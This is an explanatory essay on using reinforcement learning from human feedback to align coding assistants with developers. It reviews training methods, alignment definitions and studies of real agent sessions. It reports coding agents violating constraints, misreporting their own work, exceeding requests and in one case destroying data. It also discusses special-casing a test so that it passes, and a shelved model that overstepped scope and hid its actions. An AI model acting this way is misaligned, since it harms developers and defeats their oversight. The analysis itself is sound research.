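# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback produce coding assistants aligned with developers?

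## How a coding assistant learns from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's reactions to its outputs. People compare the outputs, rate them or simply use them. The laboratory converts those reactions into a number, the reward, and training adjusts the model so that its outputs receive higher rewards. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on language models that summarise text. Laboratories now also use it for coding assistants, the language-model tools that developers use to write software. The method suits code partly because a developer can usually tell which of two suggestions she prefers, even though nobody has a formula for that preference. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* that what makes a suggestion good depends largely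 on the developer and the context. Some developers want short, efficient code, and others want readable code with plenty of comments.

Coding assistants take three forms. The oldest is code completion, which predicts what comes next as the developer types. The developer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or types something else to reject it. A chat assistant responds to requests in ordinary language with code, an explanation or both. A coding agent searches and edits the project's files, runs commands and continues for many steps before it returns a set of changes. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company that makes the Cursor code editor, dates the widespread adoption of agents to the year before its publication. As a result, people have more code to judge. In the benchmark that Cursor built from its engineers' sessions, the median task changes 181 lines.

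All three forms go through much the same stages of training, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. For code models, much of that text is source code. *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to assemble it, which is to collect public projects from GitHub, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and add some mathematics and ordinary prose. For code completion, laboratories also split files into a beginning, a middle and an end and put the middle last, so that the model learns to fill a gap from the code on both sides.

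After pretraining, the model can write functions of average or poor quality, since public code contains plenty of both. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a coding assistant that needs to understand common programming mistakes to correct them, but should write code that resembles the rare high-quality work in its training data.

Supervised fine-tuning is the first attempt to close that gap. People write good responses to a set of requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the standard template in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, and their fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. Code was rare in their data, but the same procedure applies to it. For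 the median request, a contractor would write a correct function and perhaps a line of explanation.

Expert examples for a model to imitate are slow to write. Pappu and colleagues add that these examples mostly show the model what to do, which makes it hard to convey what to avoid.

### Comparisons and the reward model

So the laboratory gives people an easier task. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same request, and a labeller says which is best. Suppose the model writes two functions. Function A sorts the list and, when the list has an even number of entries, averages the middle two. Function B is a single line that sorts the list and returns the entry at the halfway point. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, A correctly returns 2.5, but B returns 3. They agree on lists of odd length.

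Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They had not written the prompts themselves, so they had to infer from the text what the writer wanted.

The laboratory then trains a reward model, which predicts these choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer, one that outputs a single score where the old one produced text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

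$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $r(x,A)$ is the score of output $A$ for that request, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The probability that a person prefers $A$ is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if $A$ scores one point more than $B$, and 95% if $A$ scores three points more.

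Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the output the labeller chose and $y_l$ is the one she rejected. Suppose the reward model scores output A one point higher than output B. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.31. If she chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the update moves the scores towards her choice. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

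These predictions are often wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups, a reward model correctly predicted the choices of labellers it was trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time.

The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a single score can only express preferences of this kind. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies a textbook on RLHF, lists ways in which real preferences are more complicated: they drift, they depend on framing, and they have several dimensions, which the reward combines into one. A developer may reasonably weigh speed against readability differently in a prototype and in a payment system, but the score can reflect this only if the request reveals which of the two she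 is working on.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Once the reward model is trained, the laboratory no longer needs a person to look at each output. The language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, writes responses to new requests, and the reward model scores them. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in detail how training uses these scores to update the policy. In one common version, the policy makes several attempts at the same request, and training compares each score with the average of the others. If one of four attempts is function A with a score of 2, and the other three are function B with a score of 1, then A is one point above the average of the others and each B is a third of a point below. The update makes the policy more likely to write A and less likely to write B.

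Left to itself, this process would chase the score wherever it led. Laboratories therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

- $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which it started.
- $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y)$ is the average reward of the outputs $y$ that the policy writes for request $x$. The full objective also averages over requests.
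- $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$, and it is zero when the two models are identical.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of moving.

The penalty exists because the reward model is only accurate on outputs similar to the ones people judged. Pappu and colleagues trained a small code-completion model with a very weak penalty, and it ended up producing only the symbol #, which opens a comment in Python. They suspect their data was the cause, because comments made up 40–50% of the lines in one part of it and every example in that part had a positive label. They had built the dataset to study memorisation, so a commercial system would probably not fail this crudely, but a weak penalty can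 let any model exploit its reward model's errors.

The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each output's new probability is its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products over all possible outputs. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the objective is highest at $\pi^*$.

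Suppose the starting model writes function A 20% of the time and function B the other 80%. The reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, and the laboratory sets $\beta$ to 0.5.

| | Starting probability | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 0.20 | 2 | 54.6 | 10.92 | 0.65 |
| Function B | 0.80 | 1 | 7.39 | 5.91 | 0.35 |

Although A scores higher, always writing it would incur a penalty of 0.805, reducing the reward of 2 to a total of 1.195. That is slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged, which earns 1.2 with no penalty. The 65–35 mixture earns 1.65 with a penalty of 0.24, for a total of 1.41. The result depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, the share of A rises only from 20% to 22%, while at $\beta = 0.1$ it exceeds 99.9%.

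No part of this calculation measures whether A is correct. If the labellers had preferred B for its brevity and the two scores had been swapped, the same formula at $\beta = 0.5$ would have raised B's share from 80% to 97%.

A real model has too many possible outputs for anyone to compute $Z(x)$, so reinforcement learning only approaches the optimum by trial and error. Laboratories can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's outputs and fitting a new reward model to them.

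### Dropping the reward model, or the human judge

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the reward that any policy implies: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so $Z(x)$ cancels. This lets the policy's own probabilities predict people's choices, so the laboratory can fit the language model directly to the comparisons. In the median example, a policy that writes A 65% of the time implies a reward gap of one point, the same as the gap in the table.

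Skipping the reward model may make a coding assistant more likely to reproduce developers' own code when the comparisons contain it. Pappu and colleagues tested a close relative of DPO and found that the models could reproduce 18–20% of one set of training examples nearly word for word. When the same examples reached the policy only through a reward model, it could reproduce 0.9% of them. The two tests used different base models, so the comparison is rough.

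A verifiable reward removes the human judge instead. A program computes the reward, usually by running tests: 1 if the code passes, say, and 0 if it fails. Given a test with an even-length list, function A earns 1 and function B earns 0, however neat B looks. Wang and colleagues are too generous in treating code that passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions) as functionally correct, since both functions would pass a test suite with only odd-length lists. Lambert observes that the KL penalty has become less common as laboratories have moved to this kind of training, and that many leave it out.

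Vendors combine the two kinds of reward. OpenAI (2025) said it used reinforcement learning to train codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex agent, both to match human preferences in style and to rerun tests until they passed. More recently, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data in the training corpus.

### Where the feedback comes from

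A laboratory can learn what people think of its assistant's code in several ways, which differ in what the laboratory observes and how long it waits to observe it.

| Source | What it observes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Paid comparisons | Which of several outputs a hired labeller ranks higher | During training, outside any real project of the labeller's |
| Votes | A thumbs up or down, or a pick between two responses | Just after the response appears, if the developer bothers |
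| Acceptance | Whether the developer takes a suggestion or types on | Within moments of seeing it |
| Edit persistence | Whether the assistant's edit is still in the codebase | After an interval that the vendor chooses |
| Follow-up messages | Whether the next message expresses dissatisfaction or asks for a correction | When the developer next replies |

Paid comparisons are the most controlled source and the most expensive. The blogger shubhamg puts their price at $1 to more than $10 per prompt in *Notes on RLHF*, a set of reading notes on Lambert's book. Votes come from people doing real tasks, but only from those who choose to vote. Anthropic discloses on its Transparency Hub that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback and bug reports, but doesn't say how much or at which stage.

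Acceptance, edit persistence and follow-up messages are behavioural feedback, which the vendor collects from developers' ordinary use of the assistant. This feedback is plentiful and tied to real work, but somebody has to interpret each action. A developer who types past a suggestion may have judged it wrong, or may never have looked at it.

The timing of a feedback signal matters as much as its cost. A developer could accept Function B within two seconds on Monday, and it could return a wrong median on Thursday, when someone first passes it a list of even length. Acceptance data would record a success, while edit persistence might reveal the error if the vendor waits until Thursday to check.

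### Two senses of "RLHF"

RLHF has a narrow and a broad sense, and arguments about coding assistants often switch between them. In the narrow sense, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* adopts, RLHF means fitting a reward model to human comparisons and then optimising a policy against it under a KL penalty. InstructGPT is the standard example. In the broad sense, RLHF is any training that raises a reward derived from people's judgments or reactions, with or without a learned reward model.

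Some product systems count as RLHF only in the broad sense. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns developers' responses to its Composer model into reward signals, but they mention no learned reward model. DPO also counts only in the broad sense, because it learns from human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Even though people wrote the tests, training on test results alone isn't RLHF in either sense, because no person reacts to the outputs.

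The distinction affects which evidence is relevant. The 69.6% accuracy on unfamiliar labellers, for instance, measures a learned reward model, so it is of little use in judging a system that scores an edit by whether the developer kept it. Judging that system requires evidence of how well keeping an edit tracks what the developer wanted from it.

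## What it means for an assistant to be aligned with a developer

"What the developer wanted" can mean what she typed, what she had in mind when she typed it, or what she would have asked for if she had known the codebase better. An assistant can satisfy one of these and fail another, so it is hard to assess whether RLHF aligns assistants with developers until someone specifies which meaning to use.

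### The possible targets

The usual starting point is *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. He considers five targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Because he splits preferences into two kinds, there are six definitions. Here they are for a developer and her assistant, with the main objections he raises:

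| Target | What the aligned assistant does | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose of the request |
| Intentions | What she intends it to do | She may be misinformed, or intend harm |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Her behaviour fits many different preferences, and people choose things that harm them |
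| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Someone has to estimate this, and informed people can still want harmful things |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | What is good for her may be wrong or unfair to others |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | Someone has to choose the values |

Gabriel uses CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, to illustrate the trouble with following instructions literally. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, and it scored highly by circling endlessly without finishing the race. A coding equivalent would be an assistant that, when asked to "get rid of the warnings", switches off the warning system. An assistant that aims at the developer's intentions avoids this, since hardly anyone who makes that request wants that.

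Of these targets, revealed preferences are the closest to behavioural feedback, so the objection about behaviour matters here. If a developer has accepted every edit that turned her failing tests green, and all of those edits also produced working code, we cannot tell from her record whether she cares about working code or only about green tests. Gabriel adds that behaviour is a poor guide to situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies. Months of routine edits reveal little about what a developer would want during an outage.

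*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that efforts to align AI systems rely heavily on preferences in practice, for example by giving people what their clicks suggest they want. It also reports an emerging consensus that such revealed preferences are not enough.

Gabriel favours values as the target, because moral principles can combine the other targets. For instance, an assistant could follow a person's directions unless doing so would harm somebody else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining them more narrowly as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. A developer who credits open-source code even where the licence doesn't require it may be acting on such a criterion. Researchers can at least ask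 people about these criteria, but the narrower definition doesn't settle whose criteria an assistant should follow when developers disagree.

### Trying and succeeding

All six definitions describe what the assistant does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses a narrower concept that he calls "intent alignment". In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he defines it as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do".

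Competence is separate from intent alignment and includes understanding the code, working out what the developer wants and writing a change that works. A failure of either could produce the one-line median function that returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. An assistant that wrote it because it overlooked lists of even length would be intent aligned but not competent enough. An assistant that noticed the error and wrote the function anyway, because short code tends to win approval, would not be intent aligned. The developer gets the same wrong median either way, but better training in mathematics might fix the first assistant, while the second needs a different reward.

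These two assistants are difficult to tell apart in practice, because labellers and developers mostly see outputs, and the outputs are identical. It is also unclear what "trying" means for a language model. A model is not necessarily trying to maximise the reward used in training, since it can learn to pursue something that merely coincided with that reward.

"What you want" is also ambiguous in Christiano's definition. It could refer to several of Gabriel's targets, so an aligned assistant might be one that tries to follow the developer's instructions, or one that tries to serve the preferences she would have if she were better informed.

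### A failing test

Suppose an online shop used to ship orders over $50 for free. Last month it raised the threshold to $75. A colleague updated the code but forgot one test, which still expects a $60 order to ship free. The code now correctly charges $6, so the test fails. The developer doesn't know about the new threshold. She sees the failure and types "make this failing test pass". The assistant can read the project's history, where the colleague recorded the change, and it has four options:

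- **Special-case the test.** It adds a line to the code that returns a shipping cost of zero for orders of exactly $60.
- **Change the code.** It restores the $50 threshold.
- **Change the test.** It makes the test expect a $6 charge.
- **Ask.** It tells her about the new threshold and asks what she wants to do.

| Definition | Special-case | Change the code | Change the test | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
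| Instructions | Permitted | Permitted | Arguable | Only postpones the task |
| Intentions | Ruled out | Arguable | Arguable | Permitted |
| Revealed preferences | Depends on her record | Depends on her record | Depends on her record | Depends on her record |
| Informed preferences | Usually ruled out | Ruled out | Permitted | Permitted |
| Interests | Usually ruled out | Usually ruled out | Usually permitted | Permitted |
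| Values | Ruled out | Rarely permitted | Usually permitted | Permitted |
| Intent alignment | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive |

Read literally, the instruction allows either the special case or the old threshold, because both make the test pass. Whether it allows editing the test depends on what "this test" means. If it means the test as written, then passing an edited version doesn't satisfy the instruction, because that is a different test.

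The special case goes against her intention. People run tests to find out whether their code works, and a test can't show that if the code has a line written to recognise the test's input. It is harder to say whether she intends the assistant to change the code or the test. She intends the shop to charge the right amount, but she also intends the assistant to fix the code, because she assumes that the test is right. These intentions conflict only because her assumption is false. An assistant that gives priority to the broader intention will update the test, and one that gives priority to the narrower intention will restore the $50 threshold.

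If alignment means following a developer's revealed preferences, the aligned choice depends on what she has done before. If she has always accepted whatever made the tests pass, the assistant could write a special case just to pass a test. Her having ignored its questions before would even be a reason not to ask.

Informed preferences handle this case best. If the developer knew about the new threshold, she would want the $60 order to cost $6 and the test to match. But this definition only corrects for missing information and poor reasoning. If she already knew the threshold had changed and just wanted a passing test to show her manager before a deadline, she might choose the special case even with full information.

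That choice would usually be against her interests, if only because someone may find the line later. An assistant aligned with values would also consider her colleagues, who rely on the test, and the shop's customers. It would normally favour updating the test as well. But if the shop's website still promised free shipping over $50, honesty might require keeping the old threshold until somebody corrected the page.

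Intent alignment depends on why the assistant acts, so it doesn't determine which action the assistant takes. An assistant could be intent aligned and still wrongly restore the $50 threshold because it missed the colleague's note. One that changed the test only because that was the easiest way to get a pass would have done the right thing without being intent aligned. Adding the special case is the hardest action to excuse, since an assistant able to write it can probably tell that the developer doesn't want it.

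The assistant should probably update the test and tell her why. If the project's history contained no explanation for the $75 threshold, the assistant should ask, since the code might be wrong rather than the test.

### What goes wrong in real sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, from 1,639 public code repositories. Most of the logs came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and the others came from Entire, which records agent sessions alongside the code. About 60% of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest in a terminal, where developers type commands.

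Tang and colleagues counted a misalignment only if the developer visibly objected or corrected the agent. They limited the study to instructions and intentions, two categories they took from *Position* (2024), a review by Hua Shen and colleagues that repeats several of Gabriel's definitions. The review treats values as the main goal of alignment, but Tang and colleagues excluded values, along with preferences, desires and interests, because chat logs cannot reliably show them.

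OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did most of the reading. It went through each session as a whole and recorded apparent breakdowns, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each record, and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 records. In 42% of the discarded records, the main problem was that GPT-5.4 had applied its own standard for how an agent should behave, usually where the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. The other 58% relied on information missing from the log, such as actions the agent might have taken outside the chat. GPT-5.4 then labelled each remaining breakdown by its form, its cause, the damage and how it ended.

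Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine (95% confidence interval 89–96%), which suggests that roughly 1,100 of the 16,118 are not genuine. On a sample of 30 sessions, annotators gave the method an average of 1.77 out of 2 for finding all the valid episodes. The labels are less reliable. On 100 episodes, GPT-5.4 matched the researchers' agreed labels 84% of the time for the form of the failure, 72% for its cause and 64% for the severity of the damage. Across all labels, it averaged 82%. When the researchers repeated the process on 500 sessions with another model, Claude Opus 4.8, it found 362 episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340, and similar proportions of each kind of failure. The shares in the table below are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the claims about causes are less so.

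| What went wrong | All episodes | Editor | Terminal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated a developer's constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | Expanded a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | Built infinite scroll when the developer asked for pagination |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | Declared all ten parts of a task complete, just before the developer hit a database error |
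| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the source files |
| Exceeded the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | Changed a slide's format when the developer asked why it was landscape |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | Used syntax that the developer's terminal didn't accept |

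The shares add up to more than 100% because 30% of the episodes have more than one label. The editor and terminal sessions involved different agents and tasks, so the differences between those columns may not be due to the setting.

In the table, faulty code looks like a smaller part of the problem than one might expect. The researchers attribute 74% of violated constraints to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Developers contributed to 44% of the episodes of misread intent by leaving a consequential gap in their requests.

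Few of these episodes would clearly count as misalignment in Christiano's sense. An agent that writes faulty code may well have been trying to write good code, and an agent that ignores a constraint may have lost track of it. The label for failing to follow a clear instruction is a residual category that describes only what happened, not the motive. For another 27% of episodes, GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause from the log. The study therefore measures how often agents fail to do what developers want but provides little evidence about what the agents were trying to do.

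In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. The researchers found 11 episodes of system damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent's changes to a login system destroyed user data. Only 9.33% of episodes had a resolution in the log, and 91.49% of those resolutions came after the developer pushed back. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on developers' oversight. That seems right, but the 91.49% figure overstates this dependence, because an episode could enter the study only if a developer had objected. The study would normally have missed mistakes that an agent caught itself before the developer noticed.

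Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of misalignment fell by about 0.8 episodes per 100 developer messages each month. Over the same period, violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes, while the shares of faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach shrank. Violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports may still have become less common, because the total fell. For example, if episodes halved while the share of violated constraints rose from 30% to 45%, the number of violations would fall by a quarter.

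The evidence is stronger for the increase in violated constraints than for the increase in inaccurate self-reports. The share of violated constraints rose significantly in both editor and terminal sessions, while the share of inaccurate self-reports rose in both but not significantly in either. Terminal sessions had more inaccurate self-reports to begin with and became more common in the later months, so some of the overall increase in inaccurate self-reports may come from this shift.

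Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and completed tasks, because it is harder to measure whether an agent respects constraints and reports honestly. This is plausible, but they didn't test it and had no access to the agents' training.

The study's biggest limitation is that it misses errors developers fix themselves without complaining in the chat. It therefore probably understates how common faulty code is relative to violated constraints, which people tend to complain about. It would also miss failures nobody noticed, such as the assistant special-casing the shipping test. The sample consists of people who chose to publish their sessions, so it may not represent developers who work on private company code.

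### How much of the agents' code survives

Entire's logs also let researchers track what happens to the agents' code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. For sessions in which agents contributed code, it compared every line the agent wrote with the developer's next commit, which is a saved set of changes to the project. In the September 2026 release, 59.4% of the lines survived, or 65.4% excluding lines that the agent itself later replaced. Developers deleted most of the lost lines before committing.

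The first release, in April 2026, had a survival figure of only 44.3%, which Tang and colleagues still cite. The improvement may partly reflect better agents, but the sample also grew from 205 repositories to 707, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 69%.

Survival is an imperfect measure of whether the developer got what she wanted. Baumann and colleagues could match lines to commits unambiguously in only 48% of sessions, and developers who gave up on an agent's work entirely may never have committed a log. A deleted line can also reappear in rewritten form, although this seems rare, since 92 of 100 audited deletions did not reappear in any form.

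A more basic problem is that developers can keep bad code. In sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where developer and agent both contributed. Yet a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.15 in shared commits and 0.12 in commits written by people alone. Developers may therefore keep more of the agent's code partly because they check it less, a possibility Baumann and colleagues also raise.

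Baumann and colleagues used an AI model to classify each message and found that developers interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts in Claude Code sessions. Tang and colleagues found only about 5 misalignment episodes per 100 developer messages in terminal sessions, many of them from the first SWE-chat release. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. Baumann and colleagues count a message as pushback if it adds missing information or redirects the agent, and several such messages can belong to a single episode in the other study. Developers can therefore object about half the time even if clear breakdowns are much less common.

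Developers often seem to get what they want in the end, even when they have to push back on the agent. The AI judge gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100.

The agents rarely asked developers to clarify details like the shipping threshold. Claude Code stopped to request clarification in about 3% of turns. That rate may be too low, given how often developers had to step in, but an agent that asked about every detail would be tiresome, and nobody knows the best rate.

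### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of two of the problems in these logs. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests, it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", and also cited its communication with the user.

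Jain described this as a trade-off. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but it also sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. In the case of the failing test, an assistant that stops to ask about the threshold looks lazy if it is judged by how many tasks it finishes, so training against laziness could teach it not to ask.

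The decision is evidence that late in 2026 a leading laboratory still struggled to get its model to stay within scope and report honestly, and that it thought the problem serious enough to delay a product. But none of the press reports gives a failure rate, so it is hard to say how far the model fell short.

Results on earlier models show that a perfect score on one test of whether a model stays within scope doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the previous Astra model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, according to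 Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI said it would investigate what had caused the regression. On 17 November 2026 it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in Codex and other products, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company also expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Early testers noticed cleaner code, more focused tests and fewer rounds of revision, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. These reports are encouraging but weak evidence that OpenAI has solved the scope problem. Filters restrict what people can ask the model to do, but they don't keep the model within the scope of a legitimate request. Developers would also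 ask for fewer revisions if they were checking its work less carefully than before.

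## The argument for RLHF, premise by premise

If current rewards favour working code over a developer's constraints, as Tang and colleagues suspect, an obvious remedy is to reward what developers approve of. The case for doing so comes from several authors, none of whom makes the whole argument. Pappu and colleagues supply most of it in the opening pages of their memorisation study, where they assert it without testing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, add two assumptions, about what people can judge and what a model can learn from them. The third source is Interconnects' *Code*, an early essay by Lambert on why code is a promising field for RLHF. Put together, the argument has five premises:

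1. Good code depends partly on goals and tastes that tests miss.
2. These are hard to capture in examples for a model to imitate, and such examples don't show the model what to avoid.
3. Developers can judge code more easily than they can specify or write it.
4. A reward learned from their judgments carries over to new requests, and training on it doesn't cost the model its skill.
5. No other method does better.

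If all five premises are true, RLHF is the most promising way to align coding assistants with developers. It is easy to confuse this conclusion with the weaker claim that human feedback supplies information that tests lack, or with the stronger claim that RLHF alone is enough. These claims need different premises, and the evidence for the premises is uneven.

### Premise 1: tests miss part of what makes code good

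Suppose two functions both return the correct median, but one is easy to read and the other is a dense expression that nobody on the team wants to maintain. A test suite gives them the same score. Pappu and colleagues add an example from code completion, where developers may prefer suggestions that stop at a natural place. Benchmarks don't usually measure this.

The earliest direct evidence comes from *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022). They recruited 49 programmers at a large technology company and showed them short Python functions written by five models of the time. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 small exercises with unit tests. Each programmer saw a model's function next to a correct one and rated how useful it would be as a starting point. Of the 213 functions that failed their tests, 90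 (42%) got an average rating of at least "somewhat useful". One of them, which counted even and odd numbers, needed only an added absolute value to work.

The 42% is probably too high for ordinary suggestions. Dibia and colleagues wanted to study cases where their automatic measures disagreed, so they chose many tasks on which the largest model's code failed the tests but closely resembled the correct answer. Such code tends to be easy to fix. Value ratings also correlated more strongly with the perceived effort of fixing the code (0.94) than with its perceived accuracy (0.87).

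The same data are fairly favorable to tests. Of the 77 functions that passed, the programmers rated only two below "somewhat useful". Passing the tests was also the best single automatic predictor of value, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.48 for similarity to the correct answer. Combining the two raised the correlation to 0.70. So in 2022, for single functions, a good deal of useful code failed the tests, but code that passed was rarely useless.

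This stops being true for changes to large projects. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes by AI agents. Most of the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in such projects. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. The adjustment is large, because when METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without saying who wrote what, they accepted only 68% of those.

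Some changes were rejected over matters of taste, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the issue or broke something else, and better tests could have caught those. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share may well be different for current agents.

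OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change. A different but equally good solution may then fail.

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, approached the question through popularity. They wrote 30 instructions about style, structure and documentation, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the number of branches in a function. They then measured how well 31 models followed them, and compared the results with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The coding ratings there rest on more than 800,000 votes. For each model, Zhong and colleagues computed

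$$\alpha\,\mathrm{IF} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Func}$$

where IF is how often the model followed one added instruction, Func is how often it solved the original problem on its first attempt, and $\alpha$ is the weight on following instructions. A mixture predicted the ratings better than either score did alone. On realistic programming tasks, the best weight was 0.4 for predicting the ratings themselves and 0.7 for predicting the order of the models. Instruction-following alone also predicted that order better than correctness alone did. On contest problems it was the reverse.

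Zhong and colleagues chose $\alpha$ after seeing the ratings, from a range that included 0 and 1, so the best mixture could not have lost this comparison. The clear margin they report is more informative, but I would want to see the same weights work on new models before relying on them.

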